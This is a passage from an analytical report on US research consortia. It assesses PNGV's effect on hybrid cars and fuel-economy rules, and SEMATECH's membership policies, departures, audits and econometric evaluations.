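The companies were not trying to build the same car, so this was not a plain defeat for PNGV. Neither Toyota's Prius nor Honda's hybrid would have met PNGV's specification. The Prius was smaller than an American family sedan, and Toyota estimated its mileage at 66 mpg in Japanese driving conditions. The Congressional Research Service reported that Toyota and Honda both had to subsidise their hybrids heavily to make them affordable.

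Sperling argues that the specification itself was a mistake. New technology usually reaches the market in expensive or specialised products, but PNGV's goal was a car that was cheap and suited almost everyone from the start. Many American households owned two or more cars, and one of those could have had a shorter range or fewer seats.

In 1996 Toyota disclosed that it was moving about half of its $1.6 billion research budget into alternative fuels and propulsion. That was about $800 million a year, not far below what the three American companies together later reported for everything related to PNGV. Toyota's lead may therefore reflect its own determination more than a general weakness of consortia.

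### Did PNGV speed up its rivals?

Sperling believes that PNGV's greatest effect may have been on foreign companies. He reports that many European and Japanese executives readily admitted seeing it as a threat and increasing their own investment in response. The foreign companies' progress then pushed the American companies to move faster, which he calls a boomerang effect.

The dates fit, because Toyota approved the Prius 21 months after PNGV's launch. However, TASC, a contractor that surveyed foreign technology for PNGV, told the National Research Council in November 1996 that the programme had had no appreciable effect in Japan and that Japanese work on advanced vehicles had declined. Toyota was then a year away from selling the Prius, so TASC had evidently missed something important. Its survey had taken only six person-months, and the Council found the presentation very superficial.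 The executives' recollections are probably better evidence, although Toyota might well have built a hybrid anyway. The evidence that PNGV influenced Europe is stronger, since the Council itself saw companies there starting or expanding programmes, apparently in reaction to PNGV.

The government wanted to make American carmakers more competitive, but if the boomerang effect was real, the program may have done more to stimulate their competitors. For anyone mainly concerned with fuel use, that would still be a success, because it hardly matters who builds the better car.

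### Components and working relations

PNGV's defenders usually point to the technologies that reached ordinary vehicles. The carmakers told GAO that they were using more aluminium and other light materials, and General Motors planned a composite truck bed for its 2001 Silverado pickup. The National Research Council credited the programme with faster drilling and cheaper ways of casting aluminium sheet. GAO did not try to determine whether the improvements it listed came from federal research or the companies' own work.

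The Council's favourite example was the companies' plan to sell hybrid pickups and sport utility vehicles within two or three years. The Council expected this to cut those vehicles' fuel use by 10% to 30%. Sperling attributes the plan largely to pressure from Toyota and Honda. Ford and General Motors announced their plans in the first half of 2000, soon after both the appearance of the concept cars and the launch of Honda's Insight, so the timing is consistent with either explanation.

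The Council's reviews are the most detailed record of PNGV, but they were never meant to judge whether the programme was worthwhile. From 1994 onwards the Council took the goals and schedule as given and measured progress towards them. Sperling thinks this gave PNGV an unintended endorsement, though he credits the reviewers with holding its managers unusually accountable. By 1997 the reviewers were reporting that none of the engines or fuel cells would come close to the cost target in time. The Council still supported PNGV because the programme had focused scattered federal research and shown government scientists what carmakers needed.

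Later assessments mostly agree that relations between government and industry improved. *A Vehicle for Change* (Trinkle, 2009), a RAND study of PNGV's working relationships, found limited technical accomplishments but a real improvement in these relations. The American Energy Innovation Council's *Case Study* (2014) makes a similar case for PNGV and the partnerships that followed it, but accepts that new vehicle technologies might have emerged without them.

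### Did it put off stricter fuel-economy rules?

Better relations with a regulator do not always benefit the public. Environmental groups argued that the carmakers were using PNGV to forestall an increase in the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, which required the cars each company sold to average at least 27.5 mpg. The Justice Department had similarly accused the carmakers in 1969 of using joint research to hold back pollution controls.

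There is strong evidence that the carmakers joined PNGV largely to avoid regulation. The partners wrote in 1993 that they hoped for breakthroughs that could "make regulatory interventions irrelevant". Robert Chapman, who led the government's technical side, later wrote that the industry's main motive was to avoid federal fuel-efficiency and emission standards. The carmakers also hoped that PNGV would replace rules in California, New York and Massachusetts requiring zero-emission vehicles.

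A company in this position may not want its research to succeed too visibly, because regulators can turn a demonstrated improvement into a requirement. When General Motors presented an electric prototype in 1990, its chief executive, Roger Smith, asked reporters, "You guys aren't going to make us build that car, are you?"

It is much harder to show that PNGV delayed tighter standards. The CAFE standard for cars stayed at 27.5 mpg throughout, and in late 2002 The Auto Channel (2002), announcing a newspaper series on the defunct "Supercar", reported that fuel economy was the worst in 20 years. But Republicans campaigning for less government had won Congress in November 1994, and the spending bills for fiscal years 1996 to 2001 barred the Transportation Department from working on higher standards, so PNGV could have made little difference in those years. PNGV also did not protect the companies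 from EPA, whose Tier 2 limits undermined the diesel engines they had chosen.

The charge is most plausible for PNGV's first year, when Clinton's party still controlled Congress and the administration chose a partnership over a fight about fuel economy. It is unknown whether the administration would otherwise have tried to raise the fuel economy standard, and Sperling lists PNGV's effect on regulation among the questions that may be impossible to answer.

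The government got very little in return for its restraint. The companies promised to use any new technology that became commercially viable, but they would judge when it was viable. The partnership agreement did not provide for stricter standards if the companies missed their targets. FreedomCAR had the same weakness. Sperling liked its research plan, but he wrote that if the Bush administration did little else about oil consumption, critics would be justified in calling the programme a way to avoid stronger fuel-economy standards.

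## Who was kept out, who left and why

Toyota, which did not belong to PNGV, brought a hybrid car to market before PNGV's members did. SEMATECH also kept out the foreign companies that led its field, although at least one had asked to join. By early 1993, three of SEMATECH's 14 founding members had decided to leave. Rules on entry and exit determine who pays for a consortium's research and who can use it. They also affect the research itself, because a member that can leave can bargain over the agenda.

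### Foreign companies

Only US-owned companies could join SEMATECH, which excluded foreign firms even if they had factories in the United States. Flamm and Wang report that SEMATECH turned away NEC, which had a US factory, in 1988. Irwin and Klenow report that it turned away Hitachi's American subsidiary that year. The evidence for NEC is better, because Tech Monitor, a technology news service, covered its bid at the time. Hitachi may have applied as well, or Irwin and Klenow may have named the wrong company.

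NEC offered to bring some of its manufacturing technology to SEMATECH if it could join. Robert Noyce, the consortium's new head, replied that SEMATECH was for the benefit of American taxpayers and industry. Critics pointed out that SEMATECH's purpose was to improve manufacturing, where Japan was ahead, and that IBM and Texas Instruments already made some of their latest chips in Japan.

SEMATECH's members had joined to win back customers from companies like NEC, and a method that cuts costs equally for American and Japanese chipmakers does not help with that. If spillovers were all that mattered, the refusal would look like a mistake. Another paying member lowers the cost for everyone, and NEC was offering the kind of knowledge that SEMATECH's own members were reluctant to share, though it might have kept its best methods back too.

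The ban kept NEC out of SEMATECH's laboratories and meetings, but members could still work with NEC elsewhere. GAO lists a 1990 agreement with AT&T on microcontrollers and a 1992 agreement with Micron to supply and market memory chips. American equipment makers also sold to Japanese chipmakers. Rockwell pointed out to GAO that the United States could catch up in chipmaking only if its equipment suppliers were competitive. But when those suppliers sold their best machines to Japan's disciplined manufacturers, American chipmakers lost much of the advantage.

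### Small companies

SEMATECH had no rule against small American chipmakers, but its minimum dues were $1 million. GAO interviewed executives at ten companies outside the consortium, and most said they had stayed out mainly because they were too small to afford the dues.

A late joiner also had to pay dues for every year since SEMATECH began. A firm joining in 1992 at the minimum rate would have owed about $5 million in its first year. The founders wanted to stop companies from waiting to see whether the consortium succeeded. The rule was a reasonable defence against free-riding, but it made joining cost more each year, just as outsiders were becoming better able to judge the consortium's value. By mid-1992 the board had agreed in principle to drop the rule but had not done so, because no serious applicant had appeared.

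Lower dues might not have brought in many more firms. Xilinx, one of the ten firms, designed chips and paid other companies to make them, so it had little direct use for research on running a factory. Four of the ten executives said SEMATECH could help them most with information about its research or access to seminars, workshops and papers. GAO suggested an associate membership that would offer some of these benefits to smaller companies.

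SEMATECH argued that its rules treated large and small members equally, because each had one vote on the board whether it paid $1 million or $15 million. This protected small companies, but only those that could afford to join.

SEMATECH's most vocal critic was T.J. Rodgers, the president of Cypress Semiconductor, another of the ten companies. Reason's *DRAM Scam*, a hostile 1992 article by a lawyer who represented foreign clients in trade matters, sets out his complaints. In 1989 Westech, which made wafer-polishing machines, refused to show one of them to visiting Cypress engineers. Rodgers learned the next year, from documents in a lawsuit over SEMATECH's local taxes, that Westech had agreed to withhold the machine from non-members for a year under the exclusivity rule that SEMATECH later dropped.

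Rodgers also told Congress that SEMATECH was giving members some of their dues back by paying them to test equipment. In one project, Intel received a $1.5 million etching machine, $700,000 to install it and $1.2 million to evaluate it. Together these came to 23% of Intel's dues for the year.

The figure overstates what Intel gained. Intel had to test the machine and report the results. Under SEMATECH's usual terms, a member could keep a machine after the test only by buying it at its depreciated value. On the schedule GAO describes, a $1.5 million machine would have cost $540,000 after two years. By the end of 1991, SEMATECH had spent $31.3 million on equipment in members' factories, about 8% of the $393 million members had contributed. Rodgers was right that some members got cheap machines Cypress could not get, but the sums were too small to change who was paying for SEMATECH.

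### LSI Logic, Micron and Harris

In October 1991 SEMATECH's chief operating officer, Bill George, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the consortium had seriously considered closing its factory. Making products there was very costly, he said, and did not directly transfer technology to the members. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal three months later, and Harris followed in January 1993. According to Irwin and Klenow, all three complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing better chipmaking processes and was giving cash grants to equipment companies. (Flamm and Wang date all three departures to 1992.)

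A company that leaves to save money has a reason to give a more respectable explanation, but Harris and LSI Logic had also told GAO that they preferred the original programme. Irwin and Klenow suggest that the firms that left were those to which SEMATECH's research was worth least. This is compatible with the companies' complaint, because a move from process research to equipment would have made the research less valuable to any company that had joined for the process research.

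The end of exclusive equipment rights may also have prompted LSI Logic and Micron to leave. SEMATECH's members lost those rights in late 1991, shortly before the two companies announced their departures. A firm with $500 million in chip sales could now save $5 million a year by leaving and still buy the same machines six to nine months after the members, though it would lose its vote and its engineers' places in Austin. There is no direct evidence that either company reasoned this way, and if the end of exclusivity had been decisive, more members would probably have left.

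Micron's later behaviour somewhat supports the complaint about the research. In 2007 it joined a SEMATECH subsidiary that worked on reducing the manufacturing cost of each wafer and chip (Quality Digest, *Micron Technology Joins International SEMATECH Manufacturing Initiative*, 2007). This work was much closer to what the departing members had said they wanted, although after 15 years Micron may have had other reasons for joining.

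NCR also disappeared from the list of members, but only because AT&T bought it. The other ten founders were all still members in 1998.

### Two years' notice

Members had to give two years' notice before leaving, so a company with $1 billion in chip sales would still owe about $20 million when it gave notice. The delay gave the other members time to cut the budget or find new members, which mattered because SEMATECH was funding equipment projects that took years.

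The rule may not have kept LSI Logic and Micron in SEMATECH for long. GAO lists both as having withdrawn in 1992, the same year they announced they were leaving. Either they had already given notice privately or SEMATECH let them go early.

Giving notice was also a way to bargain. Press reports in February 1994 said that AT&T's chip business had given notice, but four years later the business, by then part of Lucent, was still a member. In 1998 Motorola gave notice that it would leave unless SEMATECH brought its research priorities closer to Motorola's interests. Tech Monitor put Motorola's contribution at $20 million a year and 20 staff. The two-year notice period is long enough for the other members to make an offer, and a company can withdraw its notice if it likes the result.

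This kind of pressure works best for large contributors. A firm that paid the $1 million minimum had the same vote as Motorola but less influence, because the rest of the consortium could easily do without its money.

SEMATECH officials proposed to GAO that the government keep funding the consortium until one of its largest members withdrew for lack of benefit. This made some sense, because a company that uses the research can judge its value better than a federal agency can. But it would have made the threat to leave much more powerful, since one dissatisfied large member could have cost all the others $100 million a year in federal money. AT&T gave notice that it would leave while the government was still paying half of the consortium's costs.

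### Staying while holding back

A member can defect openly by leaving, or it can stay and contribute less than it could, which is harder for the other members to detect. SEMATECH set each company's dues by formula, but each company chose which engineers to send and what they could talk about.

There is little sign that member companies held back good staff. The company executives on SEMATECH's main technical board rated the quality of its assignees as high or very high, and almost all of the 19 returned assignees GAO interviewed said they would accept the post again. The executives were partly judging their own companies' choices, so their ratings are not independent.

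Members held back knowledge, especially of their complete manufacturing processes, and a notice period could not have prevented this. A rule that would prevent it is hard to write, because the other members may not know what a company is withholding.

Most members were also unwilling to pay more than the formula required. In 1992 GAO asked whether they would make up the difference if the government cut its annual contribution from $100 million to $80 million. Ten of the 12 remaining members said or implied they would not, although an equal split would have cost each of the 12 less than $1.7 million a year. Texas Instruments and AT&T said the money would have to come from their own research. The members wanted to keep their federal funding, so they had a reason to sound inflexible. Motorola, however, thought the members would find an appropriate solution.

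### The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) had more trouble keeping its members satisfied. American companies founded it in 1982, largely in response to a Japanese government project on artificial intelligence, and it lasted until about 2001. Its budget was about $55 million a year, almost all of it private, according to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992).

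MCC's founders planned risky projects lasting six to ten years, the kind of research for which the economic case for consortia is strongest. But members paid every year, and some grew concerned that MCC was producing little they could sell. By the early 1990s, MCC had added short-term projects, put more emphasis on incremental improvements, and begun to work on relations between manufacturers and suppliers, as SEMATECH had.

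MCC also hired many of its researchers from outside the member companies, which the National Academies thought had hindered the transfer of results. SEMATECH relied on assignees, who took what they had learned back to their companies. The difference in staffing probably mattered, but long-term research is also harder to use straight away, whoever does it.

Eight of SEMATECH's 14 founders, including Motorola, Hewlett-Packard and Harris, are among the 21 shareholders that the National Academies lists for MCC. A dislike of joint research therefore doesn't fully explain their impatience with MCC. MCC's other shareholders included Boeing, Kodak and Westinghouse, which competed less directly with the chipmakers but shared fewer problems with them. MCC also had 35 associate firms, so it already had something like the cheaper membership tier that GAO suggested for SEMATECH.

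### Why most members stayed

SEMATECH's members could expect to use its research within two or three years, much sooner than MCC's members could use theirs. Federal matching funds also made membership good value until 1996, but members kept paying after the match ended. They also got early access to new machines, experience for their engineers in Austin, and a say in the industry's standards. One member told GAO that no single chipmaker had enough purchasing power to make suppliers adopt standard connections between factory machines. A company that left would probably still have to buy equipment built to the common standards, but it would no longer help write them.

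### Admitting foreign chipmakers

By 1995 SEMATECH was preparing to lose its federal funding. Ham and colleagues report that it both reduced its research and found more members to help pay for it. The American chip industry had recovered, so SEMATECH's members had less reason to fear helping foreign competitors. The planned move to 300-millimetre wafers also gave them a reason to cooperate with those competitors, because a common standard is more useful when more of the world's chipmakers adopt it.

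SEMATECH admitted foreign companies in stages. The first was the International 300mm Initiative, a separate subsidiary that cost each member only about $2 million for its first 18 months. Early plans had called for a budget of up to $100 million a year, but the companies chose something smaller. In 1998 SEMATECH set up International SEMATECH, which had a wider research programme, and Hyundai, Philips, Siemens, STMicroelectronics and Taiwan's TSMC joined. According to Semiconductor Digest, SEMATECH's chief executive, Mark Melliar-Smith, called international membership the most cost-effective way for the industry to keep improving productivity and said that support for American equipment makers would continue.

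Some officials in Washington objected that research American taxpayers had paid for would benefit foreign companies. In response, SEMATECH required the new members to get written permission to see unpublished data from federally supported work, and it gave them no guaranteed right to license its patents. These limits protected the earlier research but still let foreign companies take part in new projects.

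SEMATECH did not invite Japanese chipmakers to join, and Ham and colleagues think their membership would probably have been politically impossible. It was still willing to work with them in other ways. Irwin and Klenow say SEMATECH refused Hitachi in 1988, but in April 1999 Hitachi announced a programme of about 27 months with International SEMATECH, involving five of Hitachi's equipment systems (Hitachi 1999).

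The South Korean companies Samsung and LG Semicon left the 300mm initiative at the end of 1997, citing the Asian financial crisis. Samsung had started working with Selete, the Japanese consortium, a few months earlier and continued after it left. The crisis may have forced Samsung to choose between the two, but it evidently thought Selete was the better use of its money.

### EUV LLC

Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices formed a private consortium called EUV LLC in 1997 to pay for research on extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print extremely fine circuits. Because the work took place at the Energy Department's national laboratories, the consortium had to settle directly with the government who could use the results.

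In 1999 the department agreed to let ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, take part in return for a promise to do some of its research and manufacturing in the United States. SEMATECH's ownership rule had not allowed foreign companies to join on such terms. ASML's Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, remained outside. The choice of which foreign firm to admit turned out to matter a great deal, because ASML later became the only company selling extreme-ultraviolet machines.

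### The later departures

International SEMATECH could replace a departing company's money more easily than the original consortium could. Two members left at the end of 2002, and ten remained. Semiconductor Digest's *Two firms leave International SEMATECH* reports that the two were thought to have paid at least $20 million of that year's $140 million budget. SEMATECH still expected to have more than $150 million the next year, because it was sharing research in Albany and elsewhere that had other funding. This arrangement also made it more dependent on its partners in New York.

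In its last years, SEMATECH's partners included equipment makers and universities as well as chipmakers. A 2015 Department of Justice notice lists several partners that withdrew, including University College London and SUSS MicroTec, a German equipment maker. Neither was a chipmaker, so their departures probably explain little about why SEMATECH closed. The State University of New York's Polytechnic Institute absorbed the consortium the same year. One group, in which chipmakers' purchasing and quality managers dealt with the supply of critical materials, survived separately by moving to TECHCET, a private advisory firm.

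## Did SEMATECH work? The evaluations

Whether SEMATECH justified about $850 million of federal money depends on what American chipmakers would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Government auditors reviewed its progress every year and were broadly favourable. Economists later tried to measure its effect on research spending, profits and share prices, but their results are much less certain, and the best-known study contains serious errors.

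### What the auditors found

GAO mostly measured SEMATECH against the consortium's own plans. In 1989 GAO reported that the target date for overtaking foreign manufacturers had slipped from the end of 1992 to the middle of 1993. The advisory council that Congress had created to oversee the consortium had not yet met in full, because nobody had appointed its industry members. In 1991 GAO found that two projects with SEMATECH's main suppliers were behind schedule.

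SEMATECH's prospects had improved by July 1992, when GAO expected it to show by the end of the year that it could make chips with 0.35-micron lines using only American equipment. But SEMATECH and several members said this would only bring American equipment level with Japanese equipment, and the aim had been to overtake it. Japanese chips would also still cost less to make, because a larger share of them worked.

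In its final assessment that September, GAO concluded SEMATECH had shown that a consortium of this kind could improve an industry's technology while spending public money properly. It was unsure whether anyone could repeat the result in another industry. It also thought the original mission was too ambitious for five years and $200 million a year. SEMATECH had tightened its management over time, for instance by cutting active projects from about 60 in 1990 to 37.

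Much of GAO's evidence came from SEMATECH, its members and DARPA, all of which had a stake in the findings. The ten chipmakers outside the consortium had less reason to favor it. Most told GAO that they had gained little or nothing from SEMATECH's research, but five said it was improving the American industry's competitive position to at least a moderate extent.

The case that SEMATECH worked is strongest for chipmaking equipment. GAO found that by 1989, four of the world's top five equipment suppliers were Japanese. Two years later, the five largest American suppliers were gaining market share again. Motorola had expected to buy most of the equipment for a new factory from foreign suppliers, but later planned to buy almost 80% of it from American ones. Intel moved $150 million of planned purchases from foreign to American suppliers.

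There are signs that the American machines improved. GAO cites a 1990 survey of equipment customers in which complaints about machines breaking down fell to sixth place after ranking first for 15 years. The companies may also have bought American partly out of loyalty to a programme they were paying for.

### Other reasons for the recovery

American chipmakers recovered too. Their share of the world market was shrinking by 3.1% a year in 1985 but by only 0.5% a year after SEMATECH started, according to VLSI Research. According to Dataquest, another research firm, their share rose from 34.9% in 1990 to 36.5% in 1991. GAO reported both firms' figures and said it was not clear how much of the change was due to SEMATECH. AT&T warned that American companies had usually held their share during recessions and lost it in the recoveries that followed.

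VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap in yields, measured at the last electrical test before cutting the wafer into chips. It compared 1986 with 1991, but the figures for the years in between, which GAO also printed, make the claim less convincing.

| Year | American yield (%) | Japanese yield (%) | Japanese lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 55 | 45 | −10 |
| 1986 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
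| 1987 | 60 | 79 | 19 |
| 1988 | 67 | 81 | 14 |
| 1989 | 74 | 85 | 11 |
| 1990 | 80 | 89 | 9 |
| 1991 | 84 | 93 | 9 |

The Japanese lead fell by ten points after 1987, eight of them by 1989 and only two in the final two years, when the consortium was fully at work. SEMATECH's factory didn't open until November 1988 and finished its first chips the following March. American companies must therefore have made much of the early improvement on their own, perhaps because the alarm that led them to found SEMATECH also made them pay more attention to their factories.

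Irwin and Klenow name three other causes, which they think may explain most of the industry's turnaround. One is the fall of the dollar. If a Japanese chip costs 1,000 yen to make, it costs $4 when a dollar buys 250 yen and $8 when a dollar buys 125. Few improvements in manufacturing could make as much difference. By 1991, processing a wafer cost about the same in either country. VLSI Research attributed this mainly to the stronger yen and higher Japanese costs for labour, land and finance, and partly to better use of equipment in American plants.

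Another cause is the 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan, which weakened Japanese competition. It took effect only about a year before SEMATECH began, so market-share figures alone cannot show how much each contributed.

The third is that microprocessors became more important and memory chips less so. A shift like this raises a country's market share even if none of its companies improves. Suppose American firms have 20% of the memory market and 70% of an equally large microprocessor market, which gives them 45% of the total. If the microprocessor market then grows to twice the size of the memory market, their share of the total rises to 53%, even though their share of each market is unchanged.

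The timing also suggests that SEMATECH was not the main cause. American chipmakers' profits began to recover in 1988, when the consortium was still building its factory. Research that improves manufacturing normally takes at least a year to increase profits.

At the National Research Council's symposium, Mowery likewise attributed much of the recovery to new products. He said good manufacturing may have been necessary but was almost certainly not sufficient. He added that Japan's long economic slump had helped, and that new chipmakers outside Japan had given American equipment suppliers more customers. SEMATECH's budget was also small compared with the rest of what American companies and agencies spent on chip research.

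Moore told the same meeting that many factors were responsible but that SEMATECH had certainly played a part. He called it a very good investment for the government because Intel now paid more tax every quarter than the government had ever spent on the consortium. This argument is weak because Intel made most of its money from microprocessors and would have paid most of those taxes without SEMATECH.

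### Comparing members with other chipmakers

The dollar and the trade agreement affected all American chipmakers, so comparing SEMATECH members with non-members can remove much of this effect. Irwin and Klenow made this comparison using the published accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, a total of 689 yearly observations.

Only six of the 71 companies were SEMATECH members: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. The other eight founders were missing because the database did not classify them as chip companies. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, so the study has just 32 yearly observations of companies while they were members.

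The table gives the averages before any statistical adjustment. Profit here means sales minus the cost of labour and materials.

| | Members, before 1988 | Members, from 1988 | Others, before 1988 | Others, from 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, % of sales | 10.5 | 11.4 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| Profit, % of sales | 23.7 | 30.6 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| Profit, % of assets | 28.3 | 28.1 | 17.6 | 19.0 |
| Investment, % of sales | 17.1 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
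| Yearly growth in output per worker, % | 9.6 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 8.9 |

Members' research spending rose by 0.9 percentage points as a share of sales, while other companies' rose by 3.9. Part of that difference may be due to young, research-heavy companies entering the industry. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each company with its own past and adjusted for its age, its research spending the year before, and industry conditions that year. They concluded that membership lowered a company's total research spending, including its SEMATECH dues, by 1.0% to 1.8% of sales.

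To turn this into dollars, they took a middle value of 1.4% of sales. The members in the sample sold $20.7 billion in 1991 and spent $2.2 billion on research, so without SEMATECH they would have spent about $2.5 billion. The difference is the study's usually quoted figure of $300 million a year. The estimate assumes that SEMATECH changed neither the companies' sales nor anything that non-members did.

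Irwin and Klenow took the fall in spending as support for the sharing hypothesis, which holds that SEMATECH spared its members from duplicating one another's research. Under the commitment hypothesis, the consortium bound its members to do research they would otherwise have skipped, so their total spending should have risen. The rise could not have been large, because it could not exceed their dues, which totaled about $100 million a year.

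The government was also paying about $100 million a year, so even if the estimate is right, taxpayers funded about $100 million of the members' savings, and the country as a whole saved about $200 million on chip research.

### What the estimate implies about the research

Irwin and Klenow's formula for effective research, which also explains why dues had to be compulsory, shows what a cut of 1.4% would mean. In it, θ is the value to a member of a dollar of SEMATECH's research relative to a dollar of its own. If 14 identical members each pay dues of 1% of sales and the federal government matches them in full, SEMATECH's research is worth 28θ% of sales to each member. A member can cut its own research by that amount and keep the same effective research. It still pays its dues, so its total spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales.

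If the fall is 1.4%, then 28θ is 2.4 and θ is about 0.09. A dollar of SEMATECH's research would have replaced about nine cents of each member's own research, or $1.20 across all 14. Irwin and Klenow did not report this value. It comes from putting their estimate into their formula, and is only as reliable as the assumption that the members are identical.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. Fourteen identical companies that together pay $100 million in dues would each have sales of about $714 million, but the six members in the sample averaged $3.45 billion. For a company of that size, 1.4% of sales is $48 million. If it paid the maximum dues of $15 million, it must have cut its own research by $63 million. SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million, so θ would be about 0.32. The same estimate is therefore consistent with a dollar of SEMATECH's research being worth either nine cents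 or about 32 cents to each member.

### Profits, investment and productivity

If members did the same effective research for less money, their profits should have risen by the amount they saved, or about 1.4% of sales. Irwin and Klenow found that members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to sales, compared with other companies, and by 2 to 5 points relative to assets. They called their profit results broadly consistent with the sharing hypothesis, but the rise relative to sales is roughly four to five times the expected 1.4%, so something else was probably helping the members.

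Whatever raised the members' profits may also have distorted the result for research. If a company keeps spending $110 million on research while its sales grow from $1 billion to $1.15 billion, its research spending falls from 11% of sales to 9.6%, a drop of 1.4 points without any cut in spending. Intel's booming microprocessor sales would have had this effect, although Irwin and Klenow report that their findings held when they left Intel out.

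They found no clear effect on investment. Their productivity estimates were so uncertain that they called the results uninformative. Whetsell and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that SEMATECH had improved the performance of American firms, but its results can't support that conclusion.

The comparison could also have missed a large benefit. The study adjusts for each year's conditions, which removes any change that affected members and non-members alike. Better factory equipment helped both groups, especially after late 1991, when suppliers could sell it to anyone. The method was therefore least able to detect the benefits of SEMATECH's equipment work, which took up about half its budget.

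Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 past and present members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending. Of the five that replied, three said it had made no difference and two said it had let them spend less.

### Flamm and Wang's re-analysis

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and ran the original code in a later version of the same statistical program, but they could not reproduce many of the published results.

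Irwin and Klenow had swapped two columns of results, so the figures labeled as research relative to sales were for research relative to assets, and vice versa. With the labels corrected, the estimates for sales over the whole period were −1.04 points when every company counted equally and −1.53 points when companies were weighted by assets. Flamm and Wang reran the analysis and reproduced the −1.53, but got −0.01 instead of −1.04 because the printed number had its decimal point two places too far to the right.

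On the unweighted estimate, SEMATECH had no effect on its members' research spending, but the weighted estimate implies savings of about $300 million. Weighting by size makes sense for estimating an industry total, because a cut at Texas Instruments affects that total more than one at a small company. But it also makes the result depend on a few very large firms.

The sample had problems too. Of the 71 companies, 10 designed chips but did not manufacture them, another 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors, and another 11 made only simple components such as single transistors. All six SEMATECH members were in the small group that made a broad range of chips, so most of the comparison companies were in rather different businesses.

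Flamm and Wang repeated the analysis with more suitable companies, then added 46 companies to the original data and extended the period to 1998. The table gives the estimated effect of membership on research as a percentage of sales, with standard errors, which measure uncertainty, in brackets. Economists usually treat an estimate as different from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

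| Companies compared | Every company counts equally | Larger companies count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Original 71, as published | −1.04 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.45) |
| Original 71, rerun | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Broad chipmakers only | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) |
| Broad and specialised chipmakers | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) |
| The same, plus firms that only design chips | 0.07 (0.80) | −1.21 (0.52) |
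| Broad chipmakers, more firms, data to 1998 | 1.24 (0.74) | −2.28 (0.92) |
| All three groups, more firms, data to 1998 | −6.53 (8.47) | −3.70 (1.37) |

The weighted estimates are all negative, and most are statistically significant. The unweighted ones range from a small rise to an implausibly large fall, and none is clearly different from zero. The standard errors mostly grew, though more data should have reduced them. Flamm and Wang suspected that SEMATECH's effect had changed over time, as its programme had, so they estimated it separately for several periods, but this did not help much.

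The one year that stood out was 1998, when members' research spending was about five or six percentage points lower, relative to sales, than the weighted analysis would otherwise predict. Chipmakers as a whole raised their research spending sharply that year. Flamm and Wang speculate that members could spend less because SEMATECH had already done some of the work, or because its new foreign members were helping to pay.

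The main method in both studies can also give biased results when the data cover only a few years, because it uses a company's research in one year to help predict its research in the next. Flamm and Wang tried another method that avoids this problem, and found that the overall effect of membership was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also found no clear effect on research by equipment suppliers that worked with SEMATECH.

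How companies recorded their SEMATECH dues could also change the estimated effect on their research spending. Flamm said at the National Research Council's symposium that he did not know how members had done this. If a company moved $10 million from its own laboratories to SEMATECH but did not count its dues as research, its research spending would appear to fall although the total had not changed. Practice probably varied, since GAO found that five members had put some of their SEMATECH costs into overhead accounts for government contracts. At the symposium, Flamm described the difference between members and non-members as about zero, but in their paper he and Wang concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had reduced members' research somewhat.

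### Why lower spending proves little

Flamm and Wang also objected that a fall in research spending, even if measured perfectly, does not show what kind of research SEMATECH did or whether it deserved a subsidy.

Irwin and Klenow acknowledged that they assumed SEMATECH's research replaced research its members would have done themselves. But Flamm and Wang describe a case in which sharing research leads companies to spend more on it. Suppose two companies must each spend $30 million on preliminary work before they can spend $20 million on a product that will earn $45 million. Alone, each would lose $5 million, so neither starts. If they share the preliminary work, each pays $15 million for it and makes a profit of $10 million. Avoiding duplication therefore raises their total research spending from nothing to $70 million.

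Commitment, by contrast, can reduce research spending. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, companies that agree on how much research to do will do less of it if spillovers are small. Spending could therefore rise or fall under either hypothesis.

The sharing hypothesis does not rule out a subsidy either. Irwin and Klenow argued that companies have every reason to pay for research that saves them money, so the government need not help. Flamm and Wang reply, using a point the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1962, that even an inventor with a perfect patent usually cannot charge each customer the full value of the invention, so some worthwhile research will be unprofitable. Companies can also do too much research, for instance when several race for the same patent, so whether a subsidy is justified depends on the case.

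If SEMATECH made its members more profitable by lowering their costs, new companies would, in the longer term, also have had a reason to enter the industry and do their own research. Total spending might then have fallen by much less than the members saved.

The two pairs of economists disagree less than this suggests. Irwin and Klenow wrote that SEMATECH might have done both, and they described their study as a small step towards estimating its value to society. Such an estimate would require evidence on how much customers and other companies gained, which neither study had. But Irwin and Klenow state without qualification in their summary that SEMATECH led its members to cut research spending by about $300 million a year, and Flamm and Wang's results do not support that confidence.

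### What members gained

Another approach is to ask what individual projects were worth to the companies that paid for them. GAO reported that, by SEMATECH's own cost model, improvements to a machine that deposits tungsten on wafers saved more than $2 million a year for each machine in full use. A company with eight of them in full use would have saved more than the maximum dues. Improvements to a tungsten-etching machine saved $180,000 a year.

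Intel believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, according to a 1992 press report that Irwin and Klenow cite. Intel had contributed about $17 million a year, or perhaps $85 million by then. The savings were Intel's own estimate, and it might have gotten some of the improvements anyway through better machines from the same suppliers.

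Formal studies of this kind were rare. *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* (Link and Finan, 1997) explains that consortium managers and member companies thought such an evaluation would lack rigour and take too much effort. *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) had already attempted one for SEMATECH. It took a sample of projects that SEMATECH had finished by April 1993 and calculated the members' rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate at which a project's savings would just repay its cost.

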